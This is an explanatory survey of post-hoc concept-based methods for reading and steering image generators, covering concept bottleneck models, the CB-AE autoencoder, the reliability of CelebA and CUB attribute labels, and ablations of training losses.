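# Post-hoc concept-based methods for interpreting and steering image generators

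## How concepts can be read and changed inside an image generator

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture. Training gives it millions or billions of numerical weights, none of which is labelled with a property such as "smiling" or "black wing". Researchers use post-hoc concept-based methods to find such properties in the numbers the generator computes while making a picture, and then to explain or change the picture. "Post-hoc" means that the method is applied after training and normally does not change the generator's weights. A concept is a property of an image that people can name and recognise, such as "red dress". A high internal value is not a concept, at least until somebody has found out what that value does.

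There are three reasons to look inside a generator rather than just type "smiling" into a text prompt, which many generators accept. First, a prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek et al., 2026) studies prompts like "a photo of a person", which don't specify gender, age or race. The resulting images tend to follow stereotypes in the generator's training data. Second, much of the research uses small face and bird generators that take no prompt. Third, when a picture doesn't match its prompt, the prompt doesn't show what went wrong.

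### From noise to image

Two families of generator come up throughout this work. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator takes a vector *z* of random numbers and outputs an image. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator. Training improves the discriminator's estimates and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator assigns its images higher probabilities. After training, only the generator is needed, and it produces an image in a single pass.

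A diffusion model makes its picture in many passes. During training, a program takes a clean image *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

*x*ₜ = αₜ *x*₀ + σₜ ε

The step number *t* sets the mixture of image and noise. At low *t* the image dominates, and at the highest *t* almost only noise is left. The network takes *x*ₜ, *t* and any prompt as input, and is trained to predict the noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. Feng et al. (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, describe flow matching, a closely related method, as a straight-line path between noise and data, along which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. The number of sampling steps is adjustable. With the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers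 Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses 40 steps, while Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, use 28.

Every image generator computes latents on the way from noise to picture. These are the internal vectors or activation maps from which the rest of the generator makes the image. The word also has a narrower use, which causes confusion. In "latent diffusion" models like Stable Diffusion, the latent is the smaller array into which a separate encoder compresses an image. The diffusion process runs on that array, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. This array is a latent in the general sense too, but most methods for reading concepts work on activations deeper inside the denoising network.

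### Cutting the generator in two

It helps to write the generator *g* as two functions, one after the other:

*w* = *g*₁(*z*),  *x* = *g*₂(*w*)

The first part, *g*₁, turns noise into the latent *w*, and the second, *g*₂, turns *w* into the image *x*. This split identifies *w* as the place to look for concepts, and it leaves the network unchanged. A module that reads concepts takes *w* as its input, and a module that changes them gives *g*₂ a different *w*.

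In a GAN, the cut can be exact. If *g*₂ receives only *w*, then *z* affects the image only through *w*. StyleGAN, a well-known GAN design, has a natural place for the cut between its "mapping network", which transforms the noise vector, and its "synthesis network", which builds the image from the result.

Diffusion models are more complicated for two reasons. First, the network runs many times, so there is a latent *w*ₜ for every step, and an edit at one step affects all later steps. Second, *g*₂ outputs a noise prediction rather than a finished image. The sampler combines that prediction with the current noisy image, which bypasses the latent.

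The other complication is that in some architectures, *g*₂ receives more than the latent. Older diffusion models mostly use a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Researchers usually take the activation of the middle block, where the grid is smallest, as the latent. But a U-Net also has skip connections. *Conditional Image Synthesis with Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that these pass features at each resolution directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, to preserve fine detail. A split at the middle block therefore leaves these features out of the latent, but it can still be useful. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding a suitable vector to the middle activations adds a smile to a face.

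Newer models mostly replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which splits the compressed image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and sends the sequence through a stack of similar blocks. This network has no narrow middle, so the usual counterpart of the U-Net's latent is the set of image-token vectors after some block *l* at some step *t*, with *g*₁ covering the blocks up to *l* and *g*₂ the rest. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the choice of block as open. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers a transformer called FLUX, argues that working on a block's output is more practical than working inside the block, because block outputs have the same form in nearly all residual transformers, while attention layers differ.

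Prompt information may also bypass an edit in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which keeps image tokens and text tokens in two streams and lets every token draw on both. Editing only the image tokens after block 14 leaves the text tokens unchanged, and later blocks still use them. The text tokens may therefore counteract an edit that contradicts the prompt.

### The concept bottleneck

The methods for building concepts into a generator began with classifiers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted a model that a radiologist could question: if the model had not found a bone spur in this x-ray, would it still predict severe arthritis? An ordinary classifier goes straight from an image *x* to a label *y* and has no place to put that question. Koh and colleagues resized one layer so that it had exactly one unit per concept, trained each unit to match human annotations,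 and let the rest of the network see nothing but those units. The path became

*x* → *c* → *y*

with *c* the list of concept values. A user can overwrite one value, say from "bone spur" to "no bone spur", and read off the new prediction. Such a deliberate change is an intervention.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck model did no worse than an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. On the birds it did slightly worse, and the best bottleneck model misidentified the species in 19.9% of photographs, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. They also used a simple linear model to predict the bird attributes from the ordinary network's internal activations. The error was 9.3%, against about 3% for the bottleneck models. This matters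 for post-hoc methods because it suggests that a network not trained to represent a concept may represent it less cleanly.

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the concept bottleneck to generators by loosening it. Ten clinical findings may be enough to grade a knee, but no list of named concepts is enough to draw a face, since it would have to include every strand of hair and every shadow in the background. The paper's concept bottleneck generative model (CBGM) therefore has a layer with *k* named concepts and an additional channel for everything else.

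The layer takes the latent *w* and works as follows. For each concept *i*, a small network computes two vectors from *w*. One, *e*ᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, *e*ᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. These vectors are called embeddings. A second small network looks at both and outputs a probability ĉᵢ between 0 and 1 that the concept is present. The layer then mixes the two embeddings in that proportion:

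*e*ᵢ = ĉᵢ *e*ᵢ⁺ + (1 − ĉᵢ) *e*ᵢ⁻

Suppose the concept is "smiling" and its probability is 0.1. The mixture is then nine-tenths the "not smiling" embedding. To add a smile, a user changes the probability to 1, which makes the mixture the pure "smiling" embedding. The rest of the generator then produces the image from this embedding and the others, which are unchanged.

Another network uses *w* to compute the unknown-concept embedding, a vector with no name or probability. The layer joins this embedding to the *k* mixtures and passes the result to the second half of the generator. If each embedding has *m* numbers, the result has *m*(*k* + 1). When Ismail and colleagues removed the unknown-concept embedding from a GAN trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rose to 44.1. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a reference set,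 and a lower score means the sets are closer. With the embedding in place, their CelebA models scored within about 0.2 of the same generators without a bottleneck, and all of these scores were between 8 and 10.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*_task + α *L*_concept + β *L*_orth

The task loss is the generator's usual loss, such as the error in predicting noise. The concept loss compares each ĉᵢ with the human label for that image using binary cross-entropy, which grows sharply for confident mistakes. For a photo labelled "smiling", a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The weights α and β set how much the two extra terms count.

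The orthogonality loss is meant to keep concept information out of the unlabelled channel. If that channel also encoded the smile, the generator could still produce one after the "smiling" probability was set to 0. The loss takes the cosine similarity between the unknown embedding and each concept embedding (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and pushes its absolute value towards 0. This guarantee is fairly weak, because two embeddings can be at right angles in every image and still vary together across images. The unknown embedding can therefore still carry information about the smile, a problem known as leakage. The loss did help in practice. Without it, the share of images that the GAN could be made to change fell from 25.6% to 19.9%.

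The layer's position depends on the generator. In a plain GAN it supplies the generator's input, in StyleGAN it follows the mapping network, and in a diffusion U-Net it comes after the middle block, where skip connections bypass it. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a bottleneck inside the network suits a one-pass GAN better than a model that runs over many steps. The paper moves the bottleneck into the compressed array that latent diffusion operates on.

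The main drawback of the CBGM is that its concept layer and generator must be trained together, from scratch, on real images with concept labels. The labels have to come from real images because a random noise vector has no visible features, such as a smile, to annotate. Ismail and colleagues therefore added an encoder to their GAN so that each latent would start from a labelled photograph. A GAN with labels for about 20% of its CelebA images steered as well as one with labels for all of them, which reduces the annotation needed. But the generator still has to be trained, so the method doesn't help someone who already has a large text-to-image model and wants to know which concepts it has learned.

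Post-hoc methods start from a frozen generator, one whose weights stay fixed. The generator makes images from noise and another model labels them, so each latent is paired with an image and its labels. Only a small module needs training. However, because the generator is frozen, this training does not push it to represent the concepts at all. If "black wing" is entangled with "black tail" in the latent of a frozen bird generator, the new module has to work with that entangled latent.

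### Predicting, explaining and controlling

Papers in this field often present one module as a way to "interpret and steer" a generator. That phrase covers three different achievements: predicting from the latent which concepts the image will have, showing that the generator uses a particular piece of the latent to produce a concept, and changing the concept in the image. An explanation needs the second. Success at one is some evidence of success at the others, but often weaker evidence than it seems.

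A made-up generator whose latent has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, shows the gap between reading a concept and changing it. Suppose *g*₁ computes *b* as an exact copy of *a*, and both are positive exactly when the face will smile, but *g*₂ shapes the mouth using *a* alone and multiplies *b* by zero. A classifier trained on *b* will predict smiles perfectly. If a researcher then takes a frowning face and raises only *b* from −2 to +2, the classifier's output flips to "smiling", but the image does not change.

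Giving the classifier both numbers does not solve this. Because *a* and *b* are identical, it can put all its weight on *a*, all of it on *b*, or half on each, and still be 100% accurate. Only one of those solutions points in the direction that fully controls the mouth, and the researcher cannot find out which by testing on more unedited images. Real latents have thousands of dimensions with a lot of partial redundancy, so a milder version of this problem can easily occur.

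The usual tool for predicting a feature is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. Ismail and colleagues object that a probe can predict a feature well even when the model's output doesn't rely on it, a problem that researchers who study language models and classifiers ran into years ago. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar point about the common practice of collecting the images that most strongly activate an internal feature and seeing what they have in common, which only establishes a correlation. Learning about causes requires intervening on the activations and looking at the new image.

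Yamamoto and colleagues separate reading concepts from changing them more clearly than most. To test prediction alone, they trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through generation. At step 6 of 28, when the image is still blurry, this model answered more accurately than a vision-language model given the blurry image. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they shuffled the activations between images, so it was not just guessing from the questions.

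In a second experiment, they tested whether the generator uses these concepts. They generated pairs of images from the same noise with prompts that differed in one attribute, such as "red door" and "blue door". They scored 1,375 components of the generator by how much each seemed to change the reader's answer, then replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components in one run with those from the other. Swapping 4 components switched the attribute in 56% of cases and swapping 32 did so in 86%, compared with about 8% and 13% for randomly chosen components. This is good evidence that the generator relies on those components for those attributes, although another AI model judged the images and nobody checked its judgments against people's. In a third experiment, they tested whether the reader could be used to control the generator. They trained a small addition to the generator's weights until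 the reader gave the answers they wanted, and checked that the images had changed to match.

Steering can also succeed without explaining much about the generator. Zaleska and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of the USA president" in SDXL, a large text-to-image U-Net, and steered 100 generations towards Barack Obama. They first trained a probe on each of 70 self-attention layers, through which different parts of an image exchange information. Steering the 20 layers with the most accurate probes worked on 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers, so probe accuracy did help identify good layers to steer. Steering all 70 worked on 91% but damaged the pictures. Part of the 51% may not be due to steering, because the prompt sometimes produces Obama anyway. Even so, strong enough steering across many layers can produce the desired face, and that alone does not show where the generator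 normally determines whose face appears.

The CBGM has an advantage here because its concept embeddings lie on the path to the image. However, the concept loss only makes ĉᵢ a good prediction and doesn't force the second half of the generator to use it. Ismail and colleagues treat the concepts with the highest probabilities as the most important ones for a given image, which seems hasty. A probability of 0.95 for "smiling" means that the face is very likely to smile, but finding out how much the image would change without that embedding requires an intervention.

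A post-hoc module may not be on the path from the latent to the image. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) contrasts the CBGM with the concept controller of Kulkarni and colleagues, a module that predicts concepts from the latent of an already trained generator. The latent goes to the module and, separately, to *g*₂. Koh and colleagues described the same arrangement in classifiers that predict concepts as a side task, where overwriting a predicted concept doesn't change the final output because no later part of the model uses it. Such a module can predict that a face is not smiling, but adding a smile also requires a way to convert the desired concept value into a different *w*.

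## Choosing the concepts and labelling the training images

A concept module can only read and change the concepts on its list, so somebody has to write that list before training starts. Researchers who work on small face and bird generators mostly take theirs from two collections of annotated photographs. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities and 40 true-or-false attributes, from "eyeglasses" to "pointy nose". CUB has 11,788 photographs of birds and 312 attributes. Ismail and colleagues tested their generators on all 40 CelebA attributes and on smaller sets of "balanced" ones, meaning those that come closest to being present in half of the images. Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, reused those sets and added one for CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution collection of celebrity faces:

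- CelebA, 8 concepts: smiling, male, heavy makeup, mouth open, attractive, wearing lipstick, high cheekbones, wavy hair.
- CelebA-HQ, 8 concepts: the same, with arched eyebrows instead of wavy hair.
- CUB, 10 concepts: size of 5 to 9 inches, perching-like shape, solid breast pattern, solid belly pattern, black bill, bill shorter than the head, all-purpose bill shape, black wings, black upperparts, white underparts.

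Classifiers are easier to train and score when about half the images have the attribute. If 3% of faces are bald, a classifier that always outputs "not bald" is 97% accurate but useless. People can still disagree about which images have a balanced attribute, and they disagree a lot about several of these.

### How good the labels are

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label the same 1,000 CelebA images independently. They also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images that show the same picture of a face twice, with differences such as brightness, and counted how often the original labels contradicted each other. These are the results for the face concepts listed above:

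| Concept | Two annotators disagreed | Original labels contradicted each other on duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouth open | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Wearing lipstick | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Heavy makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Wavy hair | 29.9% | 8.7% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40.6% | 8.5% |
| High cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% |

The annotators' labels for "high cheekbones" were about as reliable as random guesses. When Ismail and colleagues checked edited faces by eye, they used only "male" and "smiling", because they considered attributes like attractiveness and high cheekbones more subjective. The eight-concept set still includes both attractiveness and high cheekbones.

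However, the original labels for "high cheekbones" conflict on only 6.8% of duplicate pairs, so the company that labelled CelebA seems to have followed a fairly stable rule, which it never published. The rule may have depended heavily on smiling. In *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018), a network trained on CelebA's labels closely linked the two attributes, possibly because smiling makes people look as if they have high cheekbones. If so, a module for "high cheekbones" is partly a second module for smiles.

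Labels can also be consistent but wrong. Wu and colleagues re-examined at least 500 images for each value of "mouth open" and found that 20.9% of the "false" labels were mistaken, against 1.6% of the "true" ones. After they corrected the labels across the collection, the share of open mouths rose from 48.3% to 63.4%, so the attribute was less balanced than the original labels suggested. Classifiers trained on the original labels were about 94% accurate on the original test labels but only about 85% accurate on the corrected ones, because they had partly learned to reproduce the mistakes. Rarer attributes can have higher error rates, and 43% of the "bald" labels were wrong. *MAAD-Face* (2020) checked CelebA's labels manually and estimated their average accuracy across all 40 attributes at 85%.

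CUB has a different problem, which is that most research on concept bottlenecks uses labels assigned to whole species rather than to individual photographs. One crowdworker originally labelled each photograph, and Koh and colleagues then replaced those labels with the majority vote within each species. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the original and replacement labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that crowdworkers were sure of raised this to 84%, so hesitant guesses explain little of the gap. The labels often disagree because the bird's pose hides the relevant part. Males and females of a species can also look different, and the vote keeps only the more common look. Crowdworkers also made errors, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

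A model trained on the species labels can score well by recognising the species and outputting its typical attributes. To test for this shortcut, Saralajew and colleagues trained a classifier that computes each concept score from one small patch of the photograph, and checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the right body part. With species labels, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts, because the classifier often used the head to predict the rest of the bird. With per-image labels, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%. The shortcut is a particular worry for generated images, since a generator can draw a bird that belongs to no species.

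### Concepts that go together

The face concepts also overlap. According to *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), 36% of CelebA images have both the "smiling" and "mouth open" labels, 40% have neither, and 12% have each one alone. A classifier that only checked for an open mouth would be right about "smiling" 76% of the time. Some correlations are expected, like the one between lipstick and heavy makeup. Others come from the choice of photographs. For example, about 53% of the women in CelebA are smiling, compared with 40% of the men.

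A generator trained on these photographs can learn the same correlations. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) describes latent vectors for 13 CelebA attributes, and the vector for "attractive" correlated positively with the one for makeup and negatively with the one for "male". In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019), moving a latent in the "heavy makeup" direction sometimes changed other facial features too. So the eight CelebA concepts may largely fall into two clusters, one of lipstick, makeup, sex and attractiveness and the other of smiles, open mouths and cheekbones, with the hairstyle concept separate.

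When two attributes often appear together in the labelled images, *Sampling Generative Networks* recommends balancing the images before computing a direction for either, so that the attributes are no longer correlated. This should be easier with generated images than with photographs, because a researcher can keep generating until there are enough examples of a less common combination, such as a smile with a closed mouth. The labeller must be able to recognise that combination.

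### Labelling the generator's own images

CelebA has labels for photographs, but training a post-hoc module requires labels for latents. These come from a labeller *M*, a model that takes the image *x* generated from each latent *w* and outputs a pseudo-label *ŷ* = *M*(*x*). Each pair (*w*, *ŷ*) is one training example, and an unlimited number can be generated. For diffusion models, Kulkarni and colleagues label the finished image and pair that label with latents computed from noisier versions of it, because a labeller would perform poorly on the noisy versions.

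They compared three labellers. The first is a set of supervised classifiers built on ResNet18, a small image network, and trained on real photographs with human labels. The second is CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that maps pictures and text into the same vector space. It is used "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples, by picking the concept value whose name is closest to the picture in that space. The third is an adapter that improves CLIP's answers using 128 labelled photographs.

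Kulkarni and colleagues tested their method on StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, trained on CelebA-HQ. They attached a concept bottleneck autoencoder, which rebuilds the latent from a list of concept values. Concept accuracy is how often the autoencoder's concept predictions agree with a separate evaluator. Steerability is the share of images without a concept that the evaluator classifies as having it after an intervention. A direct intervention changes the concept's value, while a gradient-based one adjusts the latent in small steps until the autoencoder predicts the concept.

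| Labeller | Concept accuracy | Steerability, direct | Steerability, gradient-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.26% | 20.61% | 29.23% |
| CLIP adapter, 128 labelled photographs | 76.08% | 21.51% | 38.73% |
| Supervised ResNet18 | 86.04% | 40.27% | 61.66% |

Labelling the images with the supervised classifiers instead of zero-shot CLIP roughly doubles steerability with either kind of intervention. The 128 photographs raised accuracy and gradient-based steerability by about 9 points each, but direct steerability by only 0.9 points. That smaller gain may well be noise, since repeated steerability tests on other generators had standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.2 points.

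Some of the supervised labeller's lead probably comes from how it was tested. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained the evaluator on real photographs with human labels, so it and the ResNet18 classifiers could learn the same conventions about who counts as attractive. Zero-shot CLIP labels images using only the word for the concept. When a module trained on CLIP's labels disagrees with the evaluator about cheekbones, it isn't obvious which one is wrong. A disagreement about an open mouth is more likely to be the module's error, because whether a mouth is open depends less on convention.

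Kulkarni and colleagues say that their methods need no real images for training and "minimal to no concept supervision". This is true of the module, but most of the paper's results, including its headline comparisons with earlier work, use labels from ResNet18 classifiers that were trained on labelled photographs. The zero-shot row of the table shows the version without any concept labels. The method still saves work, because the labelled images no longer have to be the generator's own training images and one labeller can be used for many generators. But anyone interested in a concept that has no existing classifier must either label some photographs or trust CLIP's labels.

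How far to trust automatic labels seems to depend on the subject and the model. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the datasets' own labels on images used to train classifiers, measuring precision (how often a label is right when the model gives it) and recall (how many of the images that should get a label do get it). On CelebA's faces, CLIP had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.65, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, had 0.69 and 0.67. On CUB's birds, CLIP had 0.53 and 0.58, while Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, had 0.97 and 0.90. Grounding DINO's result is surprisingly high if the reference labels were the usual species-level ones, which crowdworkers looking at the same birds match only 82% of the time.

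CLIP did worst on computer renderings of simple coloured shapes, with precision and recall of about 0.3. Debole and colleagues suspect that such pictures are too unlike its training data. CLIP could also label generated images poorly when they look strange.

A few hundred human labels may be a good compromise. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) fitted a Gaussian process for each concept. This statistical model predicts an image's label from labelled images with similar CLIP embeddings and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. With 340 labelled CelebA photographs, the method scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Three methods that took their concept labels from vision-language models scored between 0.54 and 0.58. On CUB, the Gaussian process method scored 0.82, against 0.79 for the best of the three. These models classified real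 images, but a similar one could label a generator's output.

### Eight concepts or forty

Kulkarni and colleagues trained the autoencoder for the CelebA-HQ generator with 8 concepts and again with 40, labelling the images with the 128-photograph adapter both times. The longer list changed the results only slightly, although it gave the module more to learn and many of the extra attributes are rare. Concept accuracy fell from 76.08% to 75.75%, while direct steerability rose from 21.51% to 22.17% and gradient-based steerability from 38.73% to 39.94%.

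However, they scored both versions only on the 8 shared concepts, so the result suggests that adding 32 concepts does little harm to the original 8 but does not show whether the module learned "bald" or "goatee". A separate test with a GAN trained on CelebA is more informative about the long list. Average direct steerability was 47.1% in the 8-concept setting and 45.5% in the 40-concept one. Because these are averages, a few concepts could still have failed completely.

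### How a labeller's mistakes reach the module

The module is trained to reproduce its labels, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes are easier to notice than systematic ones. When Ismail and colleagues trained generators on randomised concept labels, concept accuracy on held-out images never rose above chance.

Moderate random label noise harms some concepts much more than others. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped CUB labels at random before training bird classifiers. With 40% of labels flipped, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%. About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the drop, with accuracy below 40%, while accuracy on the rest stayed near 99%. Noise also made interventions less effective. Correcting every concept by hand gave the right species 99.8% of the time in the model trained on clean labels, but 53.1% in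 the one trained on noisy labels. Some of this damage is avoidable, since *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, in similar experiments, a different training loss makes classifiers more resistant to flipped labels.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a module can learn them perfectly. Ismail and colleagues swapped the labels for two painters, Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade, before training a diffusion model. Increasing the "Kinkade" concept then produced images in van Gogh's style, and vice versa. Such a model would still score well against the swapped labels. Correlated features can cause similar mistakes that are harder to notice. If a labeller treats every open mouth as a smile, the module will learn to predict open mouths under the name "smiling". This would affect the concept bottleneck autoencoder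 in a second way, because the labeller also judges its edited images during training and would favour edits that open the mouth.

A researcher can catch much of this before training anything, with a few hundred generated images and two people to label them. If the two disagree about a concept as often as Wu and colleagues' annotators did about cheekbones, the concept should be defined better or dropped. Wu and colleagues wrote a detailed definition of an open mouth that covered cases such as a cigarette between the lips, and added a third value, "information not visible", for faces behind microphones. Once people agree, their labels can be used to check the labeller. The researcher should count errors separately for "present" and "absent", because an overall error rate would have hidden how lopsided CelebA's mistakes about open mouths were.

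Labels for correlated concepts should be checked on images that show one concept without the other. The imaginary labeller that only checks for open mouths is right on 76% of faces but wrong on every closed-mouth smile. A random sample of 300 images with CelebA's proportions would include about 36 closed-mouth smiles, enough to reveal the problem. Rarer combinations, such as heavy makeup without lipstick, may need a deliberate search. People should do this search, because a labeller that confuses the two concepts will also fail to find images with only one of them.

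## Training a concept bottleneck autoencoder in a frozen generator

Once a labeller has produced pseudo-labels for a generator's images, Kulkarni and colleagues use them to train a concept bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE), which goes into the generator at the cut between *g*₁ and *g*₂. It consists of two small networks. The encoder *E* compresses the latent *w* into a short list of numbers *c*. The decoder *D* expands *c* into a new latent *w*′, and the second half of the generator turns that into an image *x*′:

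*c* = *E*(*w*),  *w*′ = *D*(*c*),  *x*′ = *g*₂(*w*′)

In a GAN, the noise now affects the picture only through *c*, as in the CBGM, but training changes only *E* and *D*.

### What the bottleneck contains

Each yes-or-no concept gets two numbers in *c*, called logits, which are scores that can take any value. One, *c*ᵢ⁺, stands for "present" and the other, *c*ᵢ⁻, for "absent". The softmax function converts the pair into a probability:

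P(concept *i* is present) = exp(*c*ᵢ⁺) / (exp(*c*ᵢ⁺) + exp(*c*ᵢ⁻))

A concept with several options, such as hair colour, gets one logit per option. The last 40 numbers in *c* form the unlabelled channel, the counterpart of the CBGM's unknown-concept embedding.

With eight face concepts, the bottleneck has 16 logits and 40 unlabelled numbers, so more than two-thirds of it is unlabelled. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the unlabelled part much smaller than the latent *w*. If it were very wide, it could copy *w*, and the decoder could then reconstruct *w* without using the concepts.

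*E* and *D* each have four layers. These are fully connected for StyleGAN2 and for DDPM, an early diffusion model built on a U-Net, and convolutional for generators whose latent is a larger grid of activations.

### Three losses for rebuilding and reading

Each training step for a GAN starts with a newly generated latent *w*, its image *x* and the pseudo-label *ŷ* from the labeller *M*. Passing *w* through the CB-AE gives *w*′ and *x*′. Kulkarni and colleagues train for 50 epochs in batches of 64 latents, minimising five losses together.

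The latent reconstruction loss is the mean squared difference between *w* and *w*′, and the image reconstruction loss is the same quantity for *x* and *x*′:

*L*ᵣ₁ = mean (*w* − *w*′)²,  *L*ᵣ₂ = mean (*x* − *x*′)²

The two losses penalise errors in *w*′ differently. *L*ᵣ₁ weights errors in all coordinates of the latent equally, while *L*ᵣ₂ weights them by how much they change the pixels, which pushes the CB-AE to preserve the parts of the latent that *g*₂ uses most. *L*ᵣ₂ would be redundant if *w*′ were perfect, since *x*′ would then be perfect too, but the bottleneck is too narrow for that.

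The concept alignment loss is the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the encoder's logits:

*L*_c = CE(*ŷ*, *c*)

For each concept, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that *E* gives to the labeller's answer. It updates only the encoder. The label describes *x*, but a person using the finished model sees *x*′, so the concept values describe the displayed picture only to the extent that *x*′ shows the same things as *x*.

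These three losses are enough to train an autoencoder that predicts concepts, but with them alone the decoder would only receive values of *c* that came straight from the encoder. Because information can leak through the 40 unlabelled numbers, the decoder could learn to ignore the logits. The other two losses therefore train the CB-AE on edited concepts.

### One intervention, step by step

An intervention swaps logits. Suppose the encoder produces the following invented values for a face with a neutral expression, and a user wants a smile:

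| Part of *c* | Before | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | −1 | 2 |
| Not smiling | 2 | −1 |
| Mouth open | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Mouth closed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 unlabelled numbers | *u* | *u* |

The swap raises the probability of "smiling" from *e*⁻¹ / (*e*⁻¹ + *e*²), or about 5%, to about 95%, and leaves the probability of an open mouth at 12%. The decoder turns the edited list into a new latent, *w*_int = *D*(*c*_int), and the frozen second half of the generator turns that into a new image, *x*_int = *g*₂(*w*_int). If the decoder is well trained, the new image shows the same face with a closed-mouth smile.

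During training, the program picks a concept and a new value at random, makes the swap, and checks the result in two ways. It first builds a target label *ŷ*_int by copying the original pseudo-label and changing only the chosen concept. In the example, the target is "smiling, mouth closed". The intervened concept loss compares this target with the labeller's verdict on the new image:

*L*ᵢ₁ = CE(*ŷ*_int, *M*(*x*_int))

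Suppose *M* gives the new image a 40% chance of smiling and a 90% chance of having a closed mouth. The smile contributes −ln 0.4 = 0.92 to the loss and the mouth only 0.11, so training pushes mainly towards a clearer smile. If the edit had opened the mouth, the second term would have grown, so the loss discourages side effects on every concept in the list. It has no term for anything outside the list, so a change of hair colour does not increase the loss unless hair colour is one of the concepts.

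This loss also requires the labeller *M* to be a differentiable model, because the gradient has to pass back through *M*, the image and *g*₂ to reach the decoder. People can label the original images, but they can't replace *M* in this loss.

The cyclic loss feeds the edited latent back into the encoder and compares the encoder's prediction with the same target:

*L*ᵢ₂ = CE(*ŷ*_int, *E*(*w*_int))

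If *E* gives the edited latent a 90% chance of smiling, the smile adds only 0.11 to this loss, even though the labeller detected no clear smile in the picture. The cyclic loss has this weakness because *E* and *D* can satisfy it with a change to the latent that *E* detects but that does not affect *g*₂'s output, like the unused number *b* in the made-up generator described earlier.

After training, a user makes the same swap without a labeller. Nobody has to decide how large the new logit should be, and the new values stay in the range that the encoder normally produces. However, the size of the edit depends on how confident the encoder was. If the logits for an ambiguous expression are 0.2 and 0.4, swapping them only moves the probability of a smile from 45% to 55%. And if the encoder has misclassified a neutral face as smiling, a swap can't add a smile, because the "smiling" logit is already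 the larger one.

### What each loss contributes

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the losses by leaving some of them out. They always kept latent reconstruction and concept alignment, which the method can't do without. These are the results for StyleGAN2 trained on CelebA-HQ, with labels from the supervised ResNet18 classifiers and direct interventions:

| Additional losses | Concept accuracy | Steerability | FID |
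| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.36% | 33.41% | 15.18 |
| Image reconstruction | 83.40% | 38.68% | 11.27 |
| Image reconstruction, intervened concept | 83.16% | 38.84% | 12.72 |
| Image reconstruction, cyclic | 86.52% | 36.95% | 18.57 |
| All three | 86.04% | 40.27% | 9.52 |

The version trained without intervention losses still steers a third of the images, even though its decoder was never trained on edited concepts. The narrow bottleneck may explain this, since it gives the decoder too little other information to reconstruct a face without using the concept logits.

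The image reconstruction loss raises steerability by 5.3 points and improves FID by almost 4, but it lowers concept accuracy by 2 points, perhaps because the encoder has to keep more detail about the picture in the same few numbers. With zero-shot CLIP as the labeller, every score was lower to begin with, but the loss changed all three measures in the same directions.

The intervened concept loss is harder to justify from these figures. Kulkarni and colleagues credit it with better steerability and image quality, but the version they compare against also lacks image reconstruction. Adding the loss to the version that has image reconstruction raises steerability by 0.16 points, far too little to distinguish from noise, and makes FID worse.

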